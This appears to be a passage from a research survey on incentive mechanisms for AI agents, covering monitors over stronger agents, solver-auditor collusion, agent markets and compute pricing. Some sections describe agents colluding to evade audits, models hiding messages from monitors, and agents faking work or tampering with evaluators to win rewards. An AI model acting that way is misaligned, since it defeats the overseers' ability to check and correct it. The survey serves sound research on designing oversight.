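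In their example, the state is good or bad with equal probability. Both agents see a high signal in the good state, but in the bad state one of them, chosen at random, sees a low signal. The human wants both agents to act in the good state and neither to act in the bad one. Each agent gets 1 more unit of utility from acting than from not acting, whatever the state.

The mechanism asks for both signals. If both agents report high, it orders them to act, and otherwise it forbids them to. It also deducts 1 from each agent that acts, which cancels the preference for acting. All that remains is a score that depends on the two reports:

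| Agent's own report | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

The scores come from a proper scoring rule that treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report. An agent with a high signal thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other's signal is high too, so it expects a score of 5/9 if it is honest and 1/3 if it lies. An agent with a low signal knows the other's signal is high, so it scores 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. Both agents score highest by telling the truth, so the human always gets the result she wants.

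With larger scores, the same method can support any rule that the agents are able to follow, because the designer can make the penalty for lying larger than any gain from it. But she has to know what each type believes about the others. The method also has bad equilibria, such as one where one agent always reports low and the other always reports high. Neither gains by changing its report, and nobody acts even in the good state.

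Bergemann and colleagues also show how to link two agents' rewards when each agent takes its own action. Both agents know the state $\theta$, and the human wants both actions to match it, but each agent has a bias that the human can't see. The human knows only that the biases point in opposite directions and how the size of one depends on the size of the other.

In the simplest case, the agents' biases are equal and opposite, say −0.3 and 0.3. Without a penalty, the agents would choose $\theta - 0.3$ and $\theta + 0.3$. A penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions moves their choices to $\theta - 0.03$ and $\theta + 0.03$, and a larger penalty would move them even closer to $\theta$.

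If the biases are −0.2 and 0.4, imposing the same large penalty on both agents would make them agree on an action about 0.1 too high. The designer can correct this by penalising the agent with the larger bias roughly twice as heavily. More generally, she can infer the size of the biases from the difference between the actions, and set rewards that cancel them without asking the agents anything.

The method needs agents that err in opposite directions. Two copies of one model would probably share a bias, in which case their agreement would reveal nothing. Bergemann and colleagues do not resolve how to set the rewards when the two biases have no known relationship.

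### A weak monitor over a stronger agent

A developer might also want a weaker model she trusts to supervise a stronger one she doesn't. Bergemann and colleagues model a monitor that can't do the task or observe the state but can tell how biased the stronger agent is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The monitor may have a smaller bias of its own.

The designer chooses how much power to give the monitor. The monitor might only be able to approve the agent or replace it with a fixed action of 1/2. It might instead set the range of actions the agent may take, or set the agent's rewards. A monitor that sets rewards can get exactly the action it wants, so the monitor's bias replaces the agent's.

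Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the agent's bias is either 0 or 0.3. As before, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the human's loss is the squared error.

| Monitor's power | Loss if agent's bias is 0 | Loss if agent's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set the permitted range | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject. Between 9% and 12%, she should let it set the range, and above 12% she should let it set the rewards. The more biased the monitor itself is, the less power it should have.

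Bergemann and colleagues then design a menu of rewards that removes both biases. The monitor reports the agent's bias, and the menu supplies a reward that cancels the reported bias. The menu also lets the agent take two extreme actions, such as 1.8 or −0.8, with rewards that make them attractive only if the report was wrong. If the agent's bias is 0.3, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would like to report 0.2, so that the agent aims 0.1 too high. But in the highest tenth of states, the agent would then choose 1.8. The monitor's expected loss would be about 0.056, compared with 0.010 if it reported honestly. The designer only needs to know a limit on how large the monitor's bias could be, not its actual value.

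This menu is very sensitive to honest mistakes by the monitor. If the monitor underestimated the agent's bias by 0.05, the agent would choose 1.8 in 5% of states, and the human's loss would be about 0.036. If the monitor could set any rewards and made the same mistake, the human's loss would be about 0.023. The menu is therefore worth using only if the monitor can measure the agent's bias very precisely.

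### Collusion between checker and checked

All these equilibria assume that the agents act separately. In the solver-auditor example, auditing earns the auditor nothing on average, so it could agree to stop without losing anything, and the solver could then misbehave every time and gain 2. The auditor would be tempted to break this agreement, because auditing a solver that always misbehaves earns 9. That temptation may be enough to stop two unrelated systems from colluding, but two copies of one model with the same aims might resist it.

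An old answer to collusion in law enforcement, which Agarwal and colleagues trace to Becker and George Stigler, is to pay enforcers enough that colluding isn't worthwhile. A higher catch reward gives the auditor more to lose by staying silent, but it can also encourage the solver and auditor to stage errors. With the original numbers, a solver that misbehaves on purpose and lets the auditor catch it loses 6, while the auditor gains 9. If the two care about their total reward, they come out 3 ahead. Doubling the penalty gap to 16, which did not improve the solver's behaviour in the basic game, would turn this into a joint loss of 5.

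The scoring method of Bergemann and colleagues has a similar weakness. In their example, honest agents average 2/3, but two agents that both always report high get 7/9 every time, and the mechanism's instruction is always to act. Each could get 1 by switching to low, so again the deal lasts only if neither switches.

Agarwal and colleagues propose random review as a safeguard. A judge, such as a human or a debate between models, examines every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. Neither the solver nor the auditor knows which answers the judge will see, and both can be penalized for an error that the auditor missed. If the auditor never flags anything, the review alone deters the solver only when the judge sees more than 25% of answers, given a penalty gap of 8, or 2.5% with a gap of 80. Agarwal and colleagues compare this with a 2012 result by the economist David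 Rahman, who showed that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find.

They have not tested random review against models that try to collude. One of their experiments replaced the auditor with a 3-billion-parameter model and still got a positive score, but it tested only whether a smaller auditor could do the job. They also cite evidence that language models can hide messages to each other in ordinary text, which would make collusion harder to detect.

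### Reliance on the final verdict

Random review depends on a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones. In the coding experiment, the benchmark's tests did this reliably at almost no cost, but few tasks outside programming and mathematics have such tests. Agarwal and colleagues reply that their theory allows for a fallible judge, as long as it rejects bad answers more often than good ones. The deterrent effect of an audit is then proportional to the difference between the two rejection rates. If the judge rejects 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, the audit rate that makes the solver indifferent rises from 25% to about 42%.

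A fallible judge can also distort the auditor's incentives, because the auditor is rewarded whenever the judge condemns an answer, rightly or wrongly. With this judge and a catch reward of 15, the auditor would gain 0.4 on average by auditing a solver that never misbehaved. It would therefore audit everything, and the solver would be penalized for one good answer in five. This is a version of Becker's worry about punishing the innocent, and heavier penalties make the problem worse.

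If the auditor decides which answers reach the judge, a judge that is right more often than not may still fail to deter misbehaviour. Suppose the judge condemns 60% of the bad answers it sees and 40% of the good ones, and a poor auditor sends it 30% of the bad answers and 50% of the good ones. The solver is then penalised for 18% of its bad answers and 20% of its good ones, so it does better by misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their method needs a source of reliable verdicts but does not provide one.

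Training can also make the judge less reliable. Research has found that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to approve its incorrect answers, including wrong programs. If the judge eventually rejects good and bad answers equally often, no audit rate or penalty will deter the solver from giving bad ones, and its good behaviour has to come from the values it already has.

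## How does a market of small agents reach one decision?

Many tasks take several steps, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps earned it. This is called the credit assignment problem. Instead of paying an auditor to inspect every step, a designer could let the agents trade. Each agent buys the right to work on the task, makes some change and sells the right to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward, and each earlier agent earns its sale price minus what it paid. No agent has to understand the whole task, and nobody has to plan the order of work.

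### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a market among the simple rules that make up a program. Each rule has a condition, an action and a strength, which works like money. When the conditions of several rules hold at once, each rule bids a fraction of its strength, and only the highest bidders act. If a rule with a strength of 80 wins by bidding an eighth of it, it pays 10, which is shared among the rules that set up its condition. The winning rule earns this back only if its action sets up a later rule that pays it, or if the environment pays a reward. A rule that doesn't help later rules act will often go unpaid and gradually lose its strength.

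More specific rules bid a larger fraction of what they have, which lets exceptions develop alongside general rules. If "turn left" is usually right but fails at a red door, a rule for red doors will outbid it there. The exception helps the general rule survive by keeping it from losing its bid on a mistake.

Credit moves slowly in this system because the reward travels back only one step each time the rules run through a sequence. A rule ten steps from the end therefore needs about ten repetitions to benefit. Holland's remedy was to add a rule that stays active throughout a plan such as going home. This rule shares in the final reward, and the next time the plan starts, it passes some of that reward directly to the rule that began the plan.

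Jürgen Schmidhuber added conservation of credit in the late 1980s. In his systems, money enters only as outside reward and leaves only as consumption. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) says that Holland's system could create money out of nothing and so cause inflation. Schmidhuber's agents also set their own bids.

Eric Baum's Hayek machine added property rights. It is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices combine knowledge no central planner could collect. One agent at a time owns the "world", meaning the current state of the task. The owner sells the world to the highest bidder, which acts on it, keeps any reward and then sells the world in turn. Agents cannot take one another's money, which Kwee and colleagues say was possible in Schmidhuber's system. Rich agents create new ones and share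 in their profits, while useless agents disappear.

*Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) reported that prices in an economy of agents came to estimate future reward, and that a new agent could enter only if its expected payoff was higher than that of its direct competitors. The test problem was to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between piles. By 1999, the system could solve harder versions of this problem than any earlier learning program could (Baum, 1999, *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*).

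The results were hard to repeat. When Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, it learned to copy stacks of about five blocks and then stopped improving. A team of five hand-programmed agents reached stacks of 30 within 1,000 attempts. Letting that team create new agents slowed it down, probably because every newcomer bid slightly more than the existing agents and so won auctions it should have lost. The researchers also extended the machine to a small maze where two places looked identical. It learned to store one bit of memory on the way and use it to tell the two places apart.

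### What the first agent earns

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) replaced the first-price auction with a second-price one and proved that the best plan for the whole task is then an equilibrium of the market. The theorem depends on how much of a task's value reaches the agents that work on it early.

Suppose a finished task is worth 10 and takes two steps. Agent A can do the first step at a cost of 1. Agents B and C can each do the second step, at costs of 2 and 3, so the half-finished task is worth 8 to B and 7 to C. For now, A gets the unstarted task for free.

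Under the second-price rule that Chang and colleagues use, B and C bid their true values. B wins and pays 7, but A receives B's full bid of 8, so the platform that runs the market has to add the missing 1. A earns 7 after subtracting its cost, and B earns 1.

A credit-conserving rule gives the seller only what the buyer pays. B still pays 7, so A receives 7 and earns 6. Under a first-price rule, B would make no profit by bidding its true value of 8, so it bids less, which economists call shading. If B knows what C can afford, it bids just above 7 and A again earns about 6. If B bids too low, C wins and the task costs 1 more than it should.

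The missing 1 can change which agents do the work. Suppose agent D can do the task alone at a cost of 3.5, while A and B together can do it for 3. Under the second-price rule, A expects to receive 8, so it values the unstarted task at 7 and outbids D, which values it at 6.5. Under the other two rules, A expects only 7 and can bid at most 6, so D wins and the task costs 3.5 instead of 3.

The next table shows what A earns under each rule if it gets the unstarted task for free, and how the result depends on the buyers.

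| Rule | Buyers B and C | Only B | B and an identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 7, platform adds 1 | 7, platform adds 8 | 7, platform adds nothing |
| Credit-conserving | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| First-price | About 6 | About −1 | 7 |

If B is the only buyer, the second-highest bid is zero. B pays nothing under the credit-conserving rule and offers almost nothing under the first-price rule. A loses the 1 it spent and has no reason to take part again, although the task would have produced a surplus of 7. Under the second-price rule, A keeps taking part only because the platform pays it 8.

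### Why the theorem needs identical copies

In the theorem of Chang and colleagues, each agent bids the most that the rest of the task can be worth if that agent acts next. Let $r_i(s)$ be what agent $i$ gains directly from acting in state $s$, after its costs, and let $s'$ be the state it leaves behind. Ignoring chance and any discount for delay, its bid is

$$b_i(s) = r_i(s) + \max_k b_k(s').$$

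In the example, B bids 10 − 2 = 8 and A bids −1 + 8 = 7. If every agent bids this way, the highest bidder at each step is the agent a perfect planner would choose. No agent can then gain by changing its bid, if it counts only its profit from the current purchase and sale.

Under the formula, A must receive 8, and the buyer pays that much only if another bidder also values the half-finished task at 8. An exact copy of B guarantees this, because B and its copy both bid 8. The winner then pays 8, and the platform adds no money.

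Without copies, the subsidy can also feed a price bubble. A buyer whose only rival bids 0 pays 0 whether it bids 8 or 100, but the platform owes the seller whatever the buyer bid. If A expects to receive 100, it can afford to bid 99 for the unstarted task, and the inflated price spreads to every earlier step.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody would join a market of perfect copies. Each winner pays what the task is worth to it and makes no profit, so an owner who faces any risk does better to stay out. Owners also wouldn't copy their own agents, and would try to stop others from copying them, because competition from the copies would eliminate their profits. This is a strong objection to an open market in which different companies own the agents. It matters less for a developer who builds a market inside a single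 system, because she owns every agent and can copy them freely.

### Auctions among language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language-model agents. The agents share one model and differ only in their prompts, and each has a prompt that determines when it is eligible to act. The winner of each auction pays its bid to the previous winner. Agents also pay rent, and those that run out of money leave. The system makes variations of the rich agents' prompts and rewrites those of the bankrupt ones. A newcomer's bid is set just above its strongest competitor's and never changes, so every newcomer gets at least one trial.

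Before training, a population of agents that could write only short passages solved 15.9% of a set of mathematics problems. After training, it solved 43.9% on average across runs and 57.0% in the best run. The same model working alone, without the length limit, solves 51.9%, so the trained population did worse on average than one unrestricted agent.

On questions about company filings, the system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for one agent with all the tools. Removing the auction lowered the average to 48.0%. The average fell much further when the system couldn't vary successful agents (33.5%) or replace failed ones with corrected versions (26.0%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from selecting better prompts rather than from bidding. Gemp and colleagues point out that these agents don't choose their bids to make a profit, so we can learn little about them from a theorem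 about strategic bidders.

In the system that Gemp and colleagues built, agents do learn to bid. The language models that do the work stay fixed, and each agent has a small separate program that estimates what a task is worth and how far to shade the bid. The researchers compared four ways of learning to shade in first-price auctions:

- **Mirror descent** lowers the agent's bids after a win and raises them after a loss.
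- **Thompson sampling** draws a random guess at the lowest winning bid from the agent's current beliefs, then bids that amount.
- **The Bayes-optimal method** chooses the bid with the highest expected profit under those beliefs.
- **PPO**, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts bids according to whether they earned more than the agent's recent average.

The first test used simulated translators rather than language models. A job earned $1 after passing through a chain of languages, and each translator could handle one link. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one translator per link, the market collapsed under both the first-price and credit-conserving rules. Buyers without rivals paid almost nothing, so earlier translators couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt. Their exit left other buyers without rivals,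 and the failure spread back along the chain. The second-price rule avoided this only with large subsidies, such as $0.88 at one step.

Adding rival translators with slightly different costs solved the problem. With two translators per link, mirror descent and PPO found the cheap route, but Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal method did poorly. Even when Thompson sampling correctly estimates the lowest winning bid, half its guesses fall below that bid and lose. The Bayes-optimal method tends to stop experimenting too early. With four translators per link, all four methods worked.

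Gemp and colleagues used first-price auctions for the remaining tests. In the News Market, agents answered questions about 1,000 invented corporate controversies, with the evidence split among four archives. Two agents competed to search each archive, and others combined the findings into an answer. In HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from two documents, ten agents each held one paragraph and three more competed to answer. The researchers compared these markets with a central orchestrator, a single model that chose every search and wrote the answer.

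| Test | Method | Correct | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | Market of small models | 73.4% | 0.10 cents |
| News Market | Central, same small model | 48.4% | 0.03 cents |
| News Market | Central, larger model | 78.8% | 1.06 cents |
| HotpotQA | Market of small models | 85.0% | 0.34 cents |
| HotpotQA | Central, same small model | 84.8% | 0.04 cents |
| HotpotQA | Central, larger model | 91.2% | 1.68 cents |

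The market figures are for mirror descent, under which both the platform and the active agents in the News Market made a profit. With PPO, accuracy fell to 40.0% in the News Market and 58.0% in HotpotQA. As competition reduced profits, even a winning bid earned less than the agent's earlier average, so PPO penalized it and the agent bid lower.

The News Market result is impressive for such a cheap model, but on HotpotQA the market cost about eight times as much as the central version of the same model and was no more accurate.

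Both markets were partly centralised. Before each auction, a central model read the task and gave every agent a usefulness score from 0 to 10, and the agents' bids depended almost entirely on that score. In the News Market, the model was instructed to score the answering agents 0 or 1 until the necessary facts had been gathered. The scores supplied much of what an orchestrator has to work out, and the central baseline didn't receive them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the auctions from that of the scoring.

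A third test used competition mathematics problems. Some agents proposed solutions, others checked or revised them, and one could submit the current answer. Work stopped when the submitter outbid the rest, so another revision happened only when some agent expected it to be worth more than stopping. The auction solved 74.8% of problems with an average of 0.28 revisions. An orchestrator that decided when to revise solved 72.6% with 0.24, and always revising twice solved 71.8%. Here too the agents relied partly on a central model's scores, but the auction appears to have been a better way to decide when more work was worthwhile.

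A related paper measures how much shading can cost. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, define welfare as the value of the task to whichever agent wins it. Earlier work had shown that at any equilibrium, a first-price auction achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible welfare. Trivedi and colleagues prove that close competition raises this minimum. If at least two bidders always value the task at a fraction $\alpha$ or more of the average highest value, the guarantee becomes

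$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{e}.$$

When the runner-up's value is always at least seven eighths of that average, as C's is in the example, the market achieves at least 95%. But this guarantee covers one auction, not a chain of them. When D beats A, D values the unstarted task more than A does, so the auction between them is efficient by this measure. The loss arises because A receives too little from the later auction.

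### Deep and wide markets

All these systems sell the entire task to one agent at a time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this a deep market and propose a wide market instead. A wide market divides the state of the task into separate goods. Each agent buys only the goods it needs, transforms them and sells the results, while others work on different goods at the same time. A steelmaker, for example, would need to estimate the value of ore but not of the whole state of the world.

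If an agent can predict the prices of the goods it makes, it can calculate what to offer for its inputs. Suppose one more unit of ore lets it make two more units of steel, which sell for 3 each. Ignoring other costs, it can offer up to 6 for the ore. Repeating this calculation from the final buyers back to the raw materials is mathematically the same as backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working out how each part affected the final error.

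Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't test the wide market. Finding prices that balance supply and demand for many goods at once is often computationally intractable, and their algorithm assumes that another procedure finds them. They also leave open how to divide ownership of a world that agents can only partly observe. Even a deep market that searches through many simple agents would be inefficient compared with backpropagation, so they suggest combining the market with backpropagation or using language models as the agents.

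### Hypotheses that bid for a decision

A market can also make a decision in one auction, without resale. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a theory of rational choice for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know. Its boundedly rational inductive agent faces a long series of decisions and contains many hypotheses about how to make them. For each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward no greater than its wealth. The agent follows the hypothesis that promises the most, which then pays what it promised and receives the actual reward.

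Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 or 0 depending on a distant binary digit of π, which it has no time to calculate. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 loses 0.4 on average each time it wins the auction, so it soon runs out of money. One that recommends the guaranteed option and promises 0.6 breaks even and can keep bidding. The agent therefore learns to take the 0.6 without proving anything about the digits of π.

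Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the average loss from false promises keeps shrinking. But each hypothesis's own allowance adds up without limit, so one that has gone broke can always save enough to bid again. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's promises don't exceed its rewards on average, and that it keeps testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more than the agent expects. If one option reliably yields a reward of at least some amount, and the agent can identify it quickly enough, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high.

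These guarantees hold in the limit, so they don't bound how many bad decisions the agent makes first. The agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers do.

Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a game like the one between Conitzer's two cars, where both do well if both are Defensive but each can gain by being Aggressive. The theorem also allows many worse outcomes, some barely better than both being Aggressive.

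### What the final reward pays for

These markets assign credit for a reward, but someone else has to choose what earns it. Trivedi and colleagues say their theory doesn't depend on where rewards come from. Rewards could come from a user's thumbs up, software tests or another model's score. The theory also leaves out side benefits, such as income an agent earns by placing an advertisement in its answer. That income could let the agent outbid one that would have served the user better.

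If the reward has a flaw, the market will pay agents to exploit it. In the two-step example, suppose agent E can fake the second step at a cost of 0.5 and the evaluator can't tell the difference. The half-finished task is then worth 9.5 to E, which outbids B by offering just over 8. A now earns about 7 instead of 6, so A profits from the fake without knowing about it. If E's trick worked better on some kinds of half-finished work than on others, A would learn to supply those kinds.

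Even if each agent in a bucket brigade considers only its own purchase and sale, the chain can behave as if it were planning ahead. If tampering with the evaluator at the last step increases the reward, buyers will pay more for any state that makes tampering easier, and the higher price will reach the agents at the start of the chain.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest replacing the fixed reward with consumers who bid for the states of the world they want. This could let a system respond to many people instead of one evaluator. But people with larger budgets would have more influence, so the designer would still face the problem of combining people's judgments when deciding how much money each person gets.

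Some alignment researchers want systems to allow *complete feedback*, meaning that a trainer can make any change she wants to the system. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that markets come close to this, because anyone can change any aspect of a learner by adding a trader that profits if the change is beneficial. They say that the claim still needs formal results and that the incentives must be designed correctly.

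The example with E shows why that condition matters. Suppose the trainer discovers the fake and adds an honest trader that, like B, spends 2 on the work. To stop E from winning, this trader has to pay at least 9.5. It collects 10, so it loses at least 1.5 on every task. The trainer can keep E out only as long as she covers these losses. The honest trader can make a profit only if she also changes the reward so that fakes no longer earn it.

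Oesterheld and colleagues' agent has a similar limitation. A trainer could add a hypothesis that recommends stopping to wait for instructions, and the agent would have to test it if the hypothesis kept predicting a higher reward than the agent expected. But if waiting earns a reward of 0.5 and carrying on earns 0.6, the agent will learn to carry on.

The trainer could also bypass the market and delete E. Bad behavior in a large neural network may be spread across millions of parameters, but E is a separate program with a record of everything it bought and sold. E is therefore easy to remove once the trainer knows what it did, though its accounts will show only that it was profitable.

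## How can prices divide computing power among AI systems?

The markets described so far sell a whole task to one agent at a time, but many systems can share a pool of computing power, so its owner has to decide how much each one gets. If she asks each system how much it needs and charges nothing, the systems have an incentive to exaggerate. Charging a price weakens that incentive because a system that exaggerates has to pay for the extra computing power it requests.

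### Finding the price

Suppose an operator has 100 processor-hours to divide among three AI systems, which value $e$ hours at $60\ln e$, $30\ln e$ and $10\ln e$. Each extra hour is worth less than the last. When the first system has $e$ hours, one more is worth about $60/e$ to it, so at a price of $p$ per hour it buys $60/p$ hours. The others buy $30/p$ and $10/p$, so total demand is $100/p$.

The operator can find the right price without knowing these formulas. Kakhbod (2011), in *Market Mechanisms with Non-Price-Taking Agents*, describes the usual method, which is to announce a price, add up the requests and adjust the price until demand equals supply. At a price of 0.5, the systems ask for 200 hours, so the operator raises it. At a price of 2, they ask for only 50, so she lowers it. If $D(p)$ is total demand, a simple rule is

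$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \alpha\,\big(D(p) - 100\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.002$, a price that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.70, 0.79 and 0.84 in the next three rounds and then approaches 1. If $\alpha$ is above 0.02, the corrections overshoot and the price keeps swinging. At the market-clearing price of 1, the systems buy 60, 30 and 10 hours.

No other division has a higher total value. The last hour is worth 1 to every system, so moving hours from one to another loses more than it gains. An equal split would lower the total value from about 371 to 351.

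### What payment deters

Suppose the third system claims to value $e$ hours at $60\ln e$ instead of its true value, $10\ln e$. The price rises to 1.5, and the system gets 40 hours instead of 10. If the hours were free, it would gain 13.9 from this lie. But it pays 60 for hours that are worth only 36.9 to it, so it loses 23.1, when it would have gained 13.0 by being honest.

However, the system can gain slightly by understating its needs. If it claims a weight of $w$ instead of 10, its payoff is

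$$10\ln\frac{100w}{90+w} - w,$$

which is highest when $w$ is about 9.1. The system then gets 9.2 hours and gains 13.07 instead of 13.03. It gives up most of an hour, but its lower demand reduces the price of all the hours it still buys.

Larger buyers have more of this market power. If the first system claims a weight of 33 instead of 60, the price falls to 0.73. The system gets 45 hours but pays less, so it ends up about 10 better off, while the total value falls by 4.4. If each of the three systems understates its needs by the amount that benefits it most, given what the others claim, they get about 51, 34 and 15 hours, and the total value falls by 0.5%. The loss can be much larger when there are many resources. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) gives an example with two agents in which strategic bidding achieves only about half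 the possible value.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule would make honesty the best strategy here. It gives the systems the same 60, 30 and 10 hours but charges each one for the loss it causes the others, which comes to 36.7, 25.0 and 9.5. The operator collects 29% less. The largest buyer pays 0.61 per hour and the smallest pays 0.95, so there is no longer a single price that shows everyone how scarce computing power is.

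Payment deters exaggeration only if a system has some other use for the money. A system that can't save its credits or spend them elsewhere loses nothing by bidding them all.

### Posted prices and devices that bid

An operator can also post a price in advance, based on a forecast. If the first system's weight unexpectedly doubles to 120, the three systems will request 160 hours at the posted price of 1, and the operator will have to ration the hours with a queue or a limit. If she sets the price from bids instead, it rises to 1.6 and the systems get 75, 18.75 and 6.25 hours.

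Electricity grids have used both approaches. Knowledge Problem distinguishes systems that send a price to thermostats, water heaters and car chargers from systems that set the price from the devices' bids. In the second kind, a surge in demand raises the price within minutes, so some devices use less.

A year-long project on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State tested the use of prices to divide electricity among more than a hundred households. *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control* (Chassin and Kiesling, 2008) describes the project's double auction, in which buyers and sellers both submitted bids. The auction set a new price every five minutes. According to Knowledge Problem, households that paid these real-time prices saved 27% on their bills, and peak demand fell by 15-17%. The market kept demand within the local power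 line's limit, which varied between 500 and 1,500 kilowatts during the project. The official report, *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects; Part I. Olympic Peninsula Project*, concluded that price was an effective way to control congestion.

This is good evidence that an auction can keep consumption within a physical limit. It is weaker evidence about AI systems, because the household devices followed bidding formulas based on their owners' settings and did not search for ways to manipulate the price.

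### When no price balances supply and demand

A clearing price exists in the 100-hour example because the systems can buy fractions of an hour and each extra hour is worth less than the last. Many computing jobs don't meet these conditions. Suppose an operator has two identical processors. System A needs both for a job worth 10 and has no use for just one. System B needs one for a job worth 6.

| Price per processor | A asks for | B asks for | Total demand |
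|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Between 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Above 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No price makes total demand equal to 2. An operator who raises the price when demand is too high and lowers it when demand is too low will move it back and forth around 5 forever, although giving both processors to A would clearly be best.

The two processors are complements for A, because each is useful only with the other. Economists have proved that clearing prices exist when resources are substitutes for every buyer, meaning that a higher price for one resource never makes a buyer want less of another. A does not meet this condition, because it stops wanting the second processor when the first becomes too expensive.

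Google's engineers also needed resources in combination, because processor time is of little use without memory and storage in the same place. In *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009), Stokely, Winget and colleagues describe an experimental market in which engineering teams used budget dollars to bid for whole bundles of these resources. A program raised the price of any resource in excess demand until no shortages remained.

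This rule avoids going back and forth but can leave resources idle. With systems A and B, the price would stop just above 5, and B would buy one processor while the other went unused, for a total value of 6 instead of 10. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't search for the best allocation. They rejected the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule because it generally takes too much computation and doesn't produce uniform prices.

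Google ran six auctions over several months. Prices rose in crowded data centres, and some large teams sold their space there and moved. Others paid a large premium to stay because moving would have required re-engineering their software. Managers making these decisions centrally would have needed to know how difficult moving would be for each team. Teams also learned to profit from price differences between auctions, and Google changed its budgeting to discourage hoarding.

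AI agents may buy services that depend on other services. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) study which patterns of dependence a market can handle in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*. Suppose there are two servers, each able to handle one job. Service X uses server 1, service Z uses server 2, and service Y uses both. Each service has one job, worth 5 for X, 5 for Z and 6 for Y. A rule that accepts the most valuable job first chooses Y, which blocks X and Z even though they are worth 10 together.

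The problem arises because the two servers' groups of services overlap without either group containing the other. One group is X and Y, and the other is Y and Z. Lovén and colleagues call this a crossing. They prove that without crossings, the simple rule finds the best allocation and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make honesty the best strategy. With a crossing, both results can fail. If X's owner falsely claims that its job is worth 7, the rule accepts X and then Z. When payments are calculated from the rule's own choices, X's owner pays only 1 and gains 4 by lying.

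Clearing prices can still exist when there is a crossing. At a price of 4 per server, X and Z are worth buying, but Y, which costs 8, is not.

In simulations with heavy demand, the simple rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds when there was one crossing, and in none when there were no crossings. Lovén and colleagues propose that an intermediary bundle the entangled services and offer buyers a simpler choice. This restored the exact result but meant accepting less work. In four of the six settings with heavy demand, a posted price that responded to demand outperformed the auction.

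### When sellers also have private information

In the examples so far, one operator has owned all the processors. In an open market, many owners may sell computing time, and each may know things about its own costs that buyers don't. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, which showed why Erika and Peter could not always trade the piano when they should, applies here too. According to Ghoroghi, the designer has to decide which property to relax and how much to lose by relaxing it.

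Suppose a seller and a buyer each have a private value for an hour of computing, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the designer requires both to report their values honestly, she has to give up one of the three things in the table.

| What the designer gives up | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Some worthwhile trades | At best, they trade 28% of the time instead of 50%, and get 84% of the possible gains |
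| A balanced budget | Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule they make every worthwhile trade, but the average subsidy equals the entire gain from trading |
| Voluntary participation | A flat fee of 1/12 each covers this subsidy on average, but buyers who value the hour below about 0.41 and sellers who value it above about 0.59 expect to lose by taking part |

A company that divides its own processors among its own systems can avoid most of this cost because it can require every system to take part and usually knows its own costs. A market among independent owners has to lose some trades or find someone to pay the subsidy.

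Some double auctions do much worse. *Double-Auction Mechanisms for Resource Trading Markets* (2019) analyses one for network capacity in which the supplier and the users all account for how their bids affect the price. In the only equilibrium, everyone bids zero and the market breaks down.

### Equal budgets and virtual agent economies

An auction favours buyers with more money, which may be unfair when AI assistants bid on behalf of people. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which the users' assistants would spend on shared resources such as processor time, datasets and priority in queues. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that a fair division should pass an *envy test*, in which nobody prefers someone else's bundle of resources to their own.

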